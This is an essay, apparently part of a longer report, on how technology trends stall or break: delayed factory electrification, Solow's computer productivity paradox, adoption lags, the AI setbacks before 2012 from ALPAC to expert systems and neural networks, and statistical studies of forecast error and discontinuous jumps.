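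According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), the most important reason for the delay was that companies already owned factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $90 to run for each unit of output. A new electric one costs $75 to run, plus $20 for the building and machines, or $95 in total. The owner of the old factory saves money by keeping it. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for a building either way, so it chooses the electric one. New methods therefore spread only as fast as companies built new factories or wore out old ones. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

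Machines also had to change, because toolmakers had designed them for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Factories needed cheap electricity too. In 1909 they generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Large regional power stations then became more efficient, and by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57 percent of factory motor capacity. A motor did not raise output by itself, so some utilities also sold advice. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free.

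Most of these obstacles were diffusion barriers, because they lay outside the motor. The early years are less clear, because slow adoption in the 1890s was partly a sensible response to an immature technology. In 1891 large factories could still run their machines more cheaply on steam.

### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright report that total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919, then by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a breakthrough in one industry, such as cars, could not explain it. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for decades, rose by half. It rose most in the industries that had electrified most, as one would expect if the new layouts let companies get more out of each building and machine.

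Unit drive can explain only part of the surge. By one estimate, manufacturing TFP rose 76 percent during the 1920s. Even if every factory had adopted unit drive in that decade and gained the 20 to 30 percent that Crocker described, this would account for between a third and a half of the growth.

David and Wright attribute much of the rest to the labour market. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and tried to keep them longer. More applicants had been to high school and could learn new routines quickly. Ford's assembly methods were spreading in the same years. David and Wright also suggest that the war had delayed investment in unit drive, so some of the surge may have been catching up.

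Other countries offer a partial check. In Britain, TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–1937, as factories electrified. In Japan it rose from 2.2 percent in 1908–1920 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, though an older set of estimates shows the 1920s as a slow decade. Electrification probably helped in all three countries, but by amounts that depended on schools, wages and the state of the economy.

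### Computers and Solow's puzzle

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth had been slow since around 1973, although companies were buying computers in large numbers. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, proposed that the history of electric power could explain the puzzle. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) On this view, companies in the 1980s were adding computers to old ways of working, much as factories had done with electric motors around 1900.

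David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), gives more detailed figures. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses obtained from all their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. Electric motors had provided about 5 percent of factory drive in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. So when Solow made his remark, computers had spread about as far as electric drive had at the start of the century.

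David adds that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most after it has passed the halfway point. A simple model shows why. Suppose the new method cuts the cost of a unit of output by a fraction k, and a share s of production uses it. If the old method costs 1, the average cost is 1 − ks. If s follows an S-curve, with ds/dt = rs(1 − s), productivity grows at the rate

krs(1 − s)/(1 − ks)

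If switching cuts costs by 25 percent, productivity grows fastest when 54 percent of production has switched. When 5 percent has switched, it grows a sixth as fast. Electric drive passed the halfway mark just before 1919, so the model gets the timing of the surge about right.

The economist Jack Triplett argued that computers and electricity cannot be compared because computer prices fell so much faster. David replied with an estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, against 7.0 percent for electricity between 1899 and 1948. This reply is weak, because the price of raw computing power was falling by more than 60 percent a year in Nordhaus's data. David's better answer is that the pace in both cases depended on how quickly companies could reorganise their work, however cheap the equipment became.

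Daniel Sichel's simpler solution to the puzzle was that computers and software were still too small a part of the economy to add more than about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. David accepts that this may be true but objects that it does not explain why TFP growth collapsed. His own theory does not fully explain the collapse either, because a delay explains why a new technology has not yet helped, but not why growth fell below its earlier rate. He has to add that companies spent heavily on learning and on failed experiments, and that official statistics missed improvements such as round-the-clock airline booking.

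One of David's parallels is also less exact than it looks. He found that the share of motors driving individual tools and machinery grew by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, and the computer share by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. But the 1997 figure is an extrapolation from the early 1990s, and when he used the total share of electric drive instead, computers spread noticeably faster than electric drive had.

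Productivity growth revived soon after David's 1990 article. Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity* cites estimates by the economist Dale Jorgenson that American TFP growth rose from 0.24 percent a year in 1990–1995 to 0.75 percent in 1995–1999, and that information technology accounted for two-thirds of the later figure. But the revival faded within about a decade, and it was much smaller than that of the 1920s, when TFP in the private economy grew by about 2 percent a year. The national figures also don't show whether reorganisation caused the revival.

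David warned against using electrification to predict what computers would do. He argued that the factory case was a reason not to write computers off in 1990, but that it did not guarantee a productivity surge or show when one would come. His caution matters because people can say of any technology with no effect so far that its effect is only delayed. We can't tell from the motor's eventual success which other slow technologies will succeed.

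### How long technologies take to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A 2008 draft gives an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so a lag of ten or eighty years would not be unusual. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries only 18 percent. The average is therefore a poor guide to how fast a particular new technology will spread.

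These lags are estimates. Comin and Hobijn usually had no record of when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from the shape of the country's usage curve. The method gave precise and plausible results for about two-thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs.

Adoption lags have shortened throughout the two centuries, a trend that began long before the internet. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Part of this fall may be an artifact of the data, because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 40 years, and countries that will adopt it late are not yet counted.

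A technology's arrival is also a poor guide to how much people use it. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but in 1889 these supplied less than 0.5 percent of their mechanical power. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. The working-paper version estimates that differences in arrival and use together account for 75 percent of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Fink and colleagues see early signs that the gap in use is narrowing for post-2000 technologies.

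Old technologies can also keep growing long after their supposed replacements arrive. Edgerton notes in *The Shock of the Old* that the world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900, despite oil, gas and nuclear power. Since the late 1960s, manufacturers have made many more bicycles than cars each year.

Even heavy use does not prove that a technology made a large difference, since people might have managed nearly as well without it. Edgerton cites the economic historian Robert Fogel, who compared American railways with canals and horse-drawn wagons. Fogel calculated that railways raised output in 1890 by less than 5 percent. Without them, the fast-growing economy would have reached the same output just a year or two later.

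### What a lag does to a forecast

Electric power kept getting cheaper while factories were slow to adopt it. By David's figures, its real price fell 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920. Slow adoption may have limited the early decline, because utilities needed many customers before large power stations paid off.

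In the simplest case, a capability's effects follow it by a fixed lag. If the capability doubles every d years and the lag is L years, the effects also double every d years, but at any moment they are 2^(L/d) times smaller than they would be without the lag. With a doubling time of two years and a lag of twenty, a forecaster who ignored the lag would predict the effects twenty years too early and overestimate them at any given date by a factor of 1,024. If the lag shrinks by one year every four years, the effects' growth rate is 25 percent higher than the capability's until the lag reaches zero.

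Factory productivity followed a less regular path, because a factory can switch to unit drive only once. Extrapolating the TFP growth of 1909–1919 would have given a rise of 2 percent from 1919 to 1929, but TFP rose 68 percent. Extrapolating the growth of the 1920s would have given a further 51 percent by 1937, but growth slowed to just under 2 percent a year, and TFP rose about 17 percent.

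## Stalls in artificial intelligence research before 2012

Artificial intelligence (AI) stalled mainly because its programs did not work well enough, even though the computers that ran them kept getting cheaper. Electric motors, by contrast, worked well long before factories reorganised around them. American funding for machine translation largely ended after 1966, British AI lost official support after 1973, and the market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s. Neural networks were a minority approach for decades before they became the leading method.

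### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a few carefully chosen Russian sentences into readable English, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." American defence and science agencies then paid for larger systems. Ten years later, these systems produced worse English than the demonstration had, because they were translating ordinary scientific articles. Many Russian words have several meanings, and a program that looks up words in a dictionary cannot determine which one the author intended. One system printed the alternatives side by side, as in "onion/bow", and another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets".

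The agencies asked for advice, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It cited a test in which people read Russian physics papers 21 percent more slowly in machine translation than in human translation, with 29 percent lower comprehension. Editors could correct the machine's text, but the US Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while human translators on contract charged $33.

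The government also did not need more translators. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that one federal service had 4,000 translators on contract and used about 300 in an average month. The ALPAC committee put government spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the total included foreign research, unrelated linguistics and computer equipment.

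Hutchins also objects that the committee compared a demonstration built for a few sentences with general systems working on unprepared text, and that it ignored what businesses might need. He accepts that the translations were poor. He writes that substantial American funding disappeared for some twenty years, though his later history, *Machine Translation*, puts the gap at about a decade. Some decline had already begun, as Georgetown's project received no money after 1963. The University of Texas kept working on translation until 1975.

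The committee still recommended that the government support research in computational linguistics, and its chairman suggested $2.5–3 million a year. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be possible, and that advances in computers would then make it economical. But it required basic knowledge that nobody had, and he wrote that it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would acquire it.

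### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants in the early 1970s. Researchers in Edinburgh, the country's main centre for AI, also wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, to review the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The council published his review, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

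Lighthill found some worthwhile results in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the work meant to connect them, which consisted of building robots and general problem-solving programs. He gave one general reason for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program plans by checking every possible sequence of actions. If it has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, the number of sequences is

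N = b^d

If a program has ten choices at each step, a computer ten times as fast lets it look only one step further ahead. If computing power doubles every two years, each extra step takes 6.6 years. Exponential growth in hardware then produces only linear growth in how far ahead the program can look. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving this combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

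Programs could avoid most of the search if their designers supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. Lighthill considered this a setback for anyone hoping to build general intelligence, because the knowledge came from people and applied to only one subject.

Some of his scepticism was justified. Researchers had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. But he thought that machine recognition of handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", and by 1996 banks could buy machines that read handwritten digits on cheques.

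According to an overview published with an online copy of Lighthill's review, Britain's academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued, but the next major programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses archives to show that the review was not entirely independent, because the council had steered Lighthill at the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the episode was partly a dispute about one laboratory and is a poor measure of how the whole field was doing.

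### Haigh's case against a winter in the 1970s

Researchers call a period of low funding and interest an "AI winter". In the usual account of the 1970s, Lighthill's review led to drastic cuts in AI funding around the world. Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh in 1971, gives this account in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the summary of a talk.

Haigh doubts that it had such a wide effect. American funding did change, but for domestic reasons. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without direct military relevance. The agency had given generous grants to a few elite laboratories, whose researchers later wrote many of the memoirs and histories of the field. Haigh suspects that their experience came to be seen as typical of the whole field.

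His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and grew 23 percent a year during the supposed winter to reach 3,500 by mid-1978. The whole association grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common during the 1970s in Google's collection of English texts. Its use had stalled in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age.

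These figures are good evidence that the AI community did not shrink, but they measure interest rather than money or results. People can join a field whose programs are barely improving. The most admired program of the decade, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, answered questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable even in that tiny world. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to replace people in every function in an organisation. Haigh agrees that the field conspicuously failed to achieve this.

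### How expert systems worked and failed

AI researchers in the 1970s increasingly concluded, as Lighthill had, that programs needed a great deal of knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University proposed copying it from human experts. His group built Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another article by Haigh in the series, describes how such systems became a business in the 1980s.

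The most persuasive example of an expert system was XCON, a program that turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into detailed assembly plans. Its first version contained 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. About one new expert-system company appeared each week, according to Peter Hart, who founded one.

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion". The engineer then ran the program on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules, and asked the expert what to change. People did most of this work by hand, so faster computers could do little to speed it up.

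Adding rules also made the system harder to check. One rule's conclusion could trigger another rule, so a rule that was correct on its own could cause a mistake when combined with others. A system with 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs of rules, and one with 960 has about 460,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but the engineers had to find the ones that did. They also had to revise the rules whenever the products or procedures changed.

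By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. This was probably still worth the expense, since even at $200,000 per person the staff would have cost less than $12 million a year, far below the savings DEC claimed. A smaller company, or one with a less valuable task to automate, could not justify such a team.

Even a well-maintained system failed outside its subject. A program with rules for blood infections had none for a broken leg, and it lacked the common sense to recognise that a broken leg was a different kind of problem. Douglas Lenat tried to solve this with Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could use. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point.

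Besides these design failures, expert systems faced barriers to adoption. Companies that bought the software found that they had to hire specialists to use it, and the boom had made specialists scarce and expensive. Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, which moved from research laboratories to start-ups at about the same time. Businesses adopted them for all kinds of records, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful companies.

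### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Many AI programmers used the Lisp language, and two MIT spin-offs sold expensive workstations designed to run it quickly. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the wider crash to the need for such specialised hardware, which could not compete with desktop computers as they got cheaper. Falling computer prices therefore destroyed part of the AI industry, but they should also have made expert systems cheaper to run. The shortage of skilled staff and the cost of maintenance better explain why companies gave up on the software.

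Governments had helped inflate the boom. In the early 1980s Japan began its Fifth Generation project, whose aims included letting people use ordinary language with computers. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national programme comparable to the space shuttle. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and Europe with ESPRIT. Japan gave up the Fifth Generation's original goals in the 1990s.

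DARPA's response, the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, was a particularly clear test of what better hardware could do. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, and they also funded faster computers. Speech recognition made good progress, but most of the other projects disappointed. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its attempt to build a self-driving military vehicle. Budget cuts were partly responsible, but the agency's leaders also shifted their focus from AI to numerical computing.

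Haigh has no doubt that this bust was real. In *Between the Booms*, he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By Nordhaus's estimates, computing power per dollar rose about 9,000-fold between 1986 and 1999. By 2010, English texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

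The decline was somewhat smaller than the figures suggest. Universities kept teaching AI, and in South Korea publications and funding rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Companies kept using hand-written rules under new names such as "business logic". Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that thousands of AI applications were in use throughout industry (quoted in Wikipedia). These programs were useful, but they did far less than the boom's promoters had promised.

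### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

Since the 1950s, some researchers had been building networks of simple units instead of writing rules. They adjusted the strength of the connections, called weights, until the network gave the right answers. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a network with only one layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns.

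The problem appears even in a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, that switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. We want it to switch on only when exactly one input is 1. Each input must then be enough alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1. No weights meet all these conditions, so a faster computer cannot find them.

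An extra layer solves this. One unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another whether both are on, and a third can switch on only when the first is on and the second is off. To train such a network, researchers then needed a way to work out how to change each weight, because an error at the output could come from any of them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of a method called backpropagation. It works backwards from the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

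In the years between, most AI researchers ignored neural networks. Rosenblatt had died, and Minsky, Simon and their colleagues led the main laboratories, where researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Patrick Winston's leading textbook did not mention neural networks, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Psychologists and researchers in engineering departments continued to work on related methods, often under names such as pattern recognition.

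Backpropagation needed a lot of computing power and many training examples. Reading digits was a good early use, because there are only ten of them and the US Postal Service could supply handwritten postcodes. Bell Labs began this work in the mid-1980s, and its system went into commercial cheque readers in 1996. Even so, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech recognition. Within months they matched a system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. They ran it on graphics processors, which provided cheap parallel computing, and easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years. The network had many layers and used a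 design, developed by Yann LeCun, that finds useful features in images with less human guidance. The approach was old, but researchers had improved it in the 26 years since the 1986 paper.

### Whether cheaper hardware rescued AI

Speech recognition offers the best evidence for Kurzweil's view that cheaper computing eventually brings machine intelligence. In the 1970s IBM researchers stopped trying to write down the rules of language and instead estimated which words were likely to follow one another. The text they used included 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case against the company. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. If that means eight hours for five seconds of speech, it was nearly 6,000 times too slow to keep up with a speaker. By the end of the 1990s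 ordinary personal computers could run usable dictation software based on similar methods.

An algorithm's usefulness depends partly on hardware. An algorithm that needs all night to process a sentence is of little use in conversation, but cheaper hardware can make it practical without any new idea. Cheap hardware also helps outsiders keep working on a neglected idea. AlexNet's three inventors, for example, did not need a national programme on the scale of Strategic Computing. This answers part of Scaruffi's objection that Moore's law measures miniaturisation and that progress in AI depends on algorithms.

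But no one could have predicted from the hardware curve alone when these successes would come. A forecaster in 1969 who knew the future price of computing exactly would still have needed to know that backpropagation would work, how much computing it required, and when enough labelled images would be available. Strategic Computing's planners expected better computers to make the methods of 1983 work on a large scale, and they were wrong about most of those methods.

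Neglect probably explains only part of the long delay. If researchers had taken neural networks more seriously in the 1970s, they might have adopted backpropagation sooner, but they would still have lacked the computers and data of 2012. Nobody knows how many years this would have saved. Neural networks could not have succeeded until hardware was powerful enough, and any further delay depended partly on ideas, data and scientific fashion.

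Cheaper hardware did not make every approach succeed, either. Cyc's developers kept adding to it through more than three decades of falling computer prices. By 2017 it contained 24.5 million rules, but IEEE Spectrum judged it nowhere near general intelligence.

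## How often trends break, and why

Most of the lasting slowdowns in the eight cases began with the technology itself or the institutions around it, not with a war, plague or depression. Studies of larger samples find that steady improvement is common but usually slow. Forecasters can use these studies to estimate how wrong a projected trend is likely to be.

### The eight cases compared

| Case and measure | Shock or obstacle | Direction of break | Length | Where | Main cause |
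|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar to 2000 | Second World War | Up, around 1944 | Lasting, though uneven | Worldwide | Electronics replaced moving parts |
| CPU performance per dollar since 2000 | Heat and leaking current in small transistors | Down, around 2005 and 2015 | Continuing in 2022 | Worldwide | Physical limits and rising costs |
| American productivity, 1929–1948 | Depression and Second World War | None after the Depression; down in the war | About 25 years to make up most of the loss | Data cover the United States | Switch to unfamiliar war products |
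| World population before industry | Mongol invasions and Black Death | Down | Growth stopped for two centuries | Several regions at once | Deaths from war and disease |
| Airliner speed | Drag, fuel use and sonic booms | Down, after 1958 | More than 65 years | Worldwide | Cost of supersonic flight |
| Cost of building reactors | Changing rules and designs, poor site management | Down (costs rose), around 1970 | About 50 years | United States and much of Europe | Mostly institutions |
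| Factory productivity from electric motors | Buildings and machines designed for shafts | Up, in the 1920s | Delay of about 40 years | United States; weaker in Britain and Japan | Slow diffusion, then reorganisation |
| AI research before 2012, by conference attendance | Programs failed outside narrow tasks | Down, after 1986 | About 25 years | Several countries, but not South Korea | Design failure |

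Shocks and stalls threaten trends in different ways. After the Black Death and the Second World War, growth eventually resumed at about its old rate, though the level stayed below the earlier trend. Progress in airliners, CPUs and American reactors stalled without any comparable shock, because further improvement became too expensive or too hard to organise. Kurzweil is therefore partly right about shocks, but a trend that has survived two world wars can still stall for these other reasons.

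A stall's cause also affects how far it spreads. Air resistance is the same in every country, and no airline flies supersonic aircraft today. Institutions vary by country, so the stalls they cause can be local. China, for example, builds reactors for about a quarter of the recent American cost.

Trends can also break upward, and forecasters miss those breaks just as badly. Computing power per dollar rose about 420,000-fold from 1945 to 1980, but someone who extrapolated Nordhaus's pre-war rate from 1945 would have expected it to rise by a little over 20 percent.

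The eight cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common any of this is. Their dates are also debatable. Jurvetson, whom Nagy and colleagues quote, warns that people can tell almost any story by choosing where each segment of a trend begins and ends.

### How fast most technologies improve

Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues measured how fast 28 technologies improved. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the results, some of which appear below. The rates are logarithmic, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

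| Technology | Improvement, percent a year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 3.1 | 22 |
| Combustion engines | 5.7 | 12 |
| Batteries | 7.0 | 10 |
| Solar power | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Aircraft transport | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3 | 2.4 |
| Computer processors | 36.3 | 1.9 |
| Optical data transmission | 65.1 | 1.1 |

The median improvement among the 28 is about 15 percent a year, and nine improved by less than 10 percent. Hybrid corn improved more slowly than any of them. Barry and colleagues estimate that its yield per acre rose by 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year, in line with Smil's figure for corn.

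An average rate of improvement can hide the fact that progress has stopped. Aircraft transport is listed as improving by 12.2 percent a year, although airliners have not become faster since 1958. Either the figure measures something other than speed, or early progress accounts for most of the average.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) offers two reasons why some technologies improve so much faster than others. One is how strongly a product's parts affect each other. If changing one component forces engineers to change five others, many good ideas become too much trouble to use. This problem is worse for machines that carry power than for chips that carry information, partly because the machines produce side effects such as waste heat. The other reason is how performance changes with size, which favours products that engineers can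 keep shrinking, such as transistors. Both reasons support the narrower version of Kurzweil's law, which covers only information technology.

Few technologies have long performance records, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate how fast technologies improve. Singh and colleagues sorted about five million American patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 groups, each covering one function and one body of knowledge. They then calculated how central each group's patents were in the citation network. Among 30 technologies with measured improvement rates, those with more central patents had improved faster. The paper uses this relationship to estimate a rate for every group.

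The groups improved by an average of 19 percent a year, but a few very fast ones raised that average. More than 60 percent of the groups improved by less than 12.5 percent a year, and about 83 percent by less than 25 percent. Only 201 groups, or 11 percent, improved faster than the 36.5 percent that Singh and colleagues give for computer chips, while 134 improved by less than 5 percent. The slowest, at 1.9 percent, was mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal. The fastest, at 229 percent, was software for managing computer networks, and the 20 fastest groups all involved software.

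The highest estimates are the least reliable. No technology in Magee's list of 28 improved by more than 65 percent a year, so an estimate of 229 percent relies on extending the relationship far beyond the measured rates. The ranking is more believable than the exact rates. The study also gives each group only one rate for the whole period, so it cannot show whether any trend broke.

The number of patents in a group, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2 percent of the variation in improvement rates. More spending may still speed up a particular technology, but differences in effort do not explain why software improves faster than hand tools.

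### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated how far forecasts of technological progress are likely to miss. They used the costs of 53 products and technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and televisions. Let y be the natural logarithm of cost and μ its average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. One way to describe a noisy exponential trend is

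yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

where eₜ is a temporary disturbance. A shortage may raise this year's cost, but the expected cost next year is back on the old line. This is how Kurzweil expects an economy to recover from a recession.

Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In this model, each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so a disturbance nₜ affects every later cost. The average growth rate stays the same, but costs do not tend to return to their old path. The model gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. This suggests that setbacks in technology costs often last, although most of the records were too short for a direct statistical test.

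To forecast cost τ years ahead, one adds μτ to the latest value of y. The error has two sources. Disturbances accumulate, and the estimate of μ is itself slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly disturbances and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate μ, the expected squared error is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The formula needs a correction when m is small. With five yearly changes, the term in brackets is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is K times the square root of that term, so it is about nine times as large after twenty years as after one.

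Farmer and Lafond tested the model by pretending to stand at many dates in the past and making 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years. Squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicted, because one year's disturbance tends to continue into the next. They added this persistence to the model:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is the new disturbance in year t, and θ is the share of it that carries over into the following year's change. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well.

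Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The previous 33 yearly changes gave μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. Over the 17 years to 2030, the logarithm of the price should therefore fall by 1.7, which gives a median forecast of $0.15. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of

0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76

and allowing for persistence raises it to 1.03. For a 95 percent band, one goes two standard deviations either way, which means dividing and multiplying the median by about 7.9. The band runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. The model gives a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

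An error of one standard deviation equals about ten years of average progress. Even though solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades, a forecaster using this method could easily be off by ten years in predicting when they would reach a given price.

Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Cost forecasts therefore need wider error bands for technologies that improve quickly.

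Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their trends broke. They did not model the breaks separately, but the breaks contributed to the errors they measured, and the forecasts were still useful. Their results are good evidence for extrapolating a trend when nothing better is available. They are weaker evidence for long forecasts, because there were signs that progress was slower than the model predicted when forecasting more than 11 years ahead.

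### Sudden jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for breaks of a different kind, in which a technology suddenly moves far ahead of its trend. It measures each jump by how many years it puts the technology ahead of the old trend. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

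AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| All jumps of at least 10 years | 88 |
| Events that caused these jumps | 63 |
| Events that caused a jump of at least 100 years from a clear earlier trend | 10 |

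Nuclear weapons caused one of the clearest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Steady progress can also cause a jump if a technology has to pass a threshold before it can do a task at all. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of flying across the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but until 1919 none could fly far enough to cross without stopping. The first one that did averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Someone tracking both the speed and the range of aircraft could have foreseen the jump.

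Many famous inventions caused no such jump. Penicillin did not cause one in American syphilis deaths, and AlexNet did not put image recognition more than ten years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered only two years. Chess programs also improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018.

The size of a jump depends on the trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship size was growing more like a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger one.

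Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Long stalls followed some jumps. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

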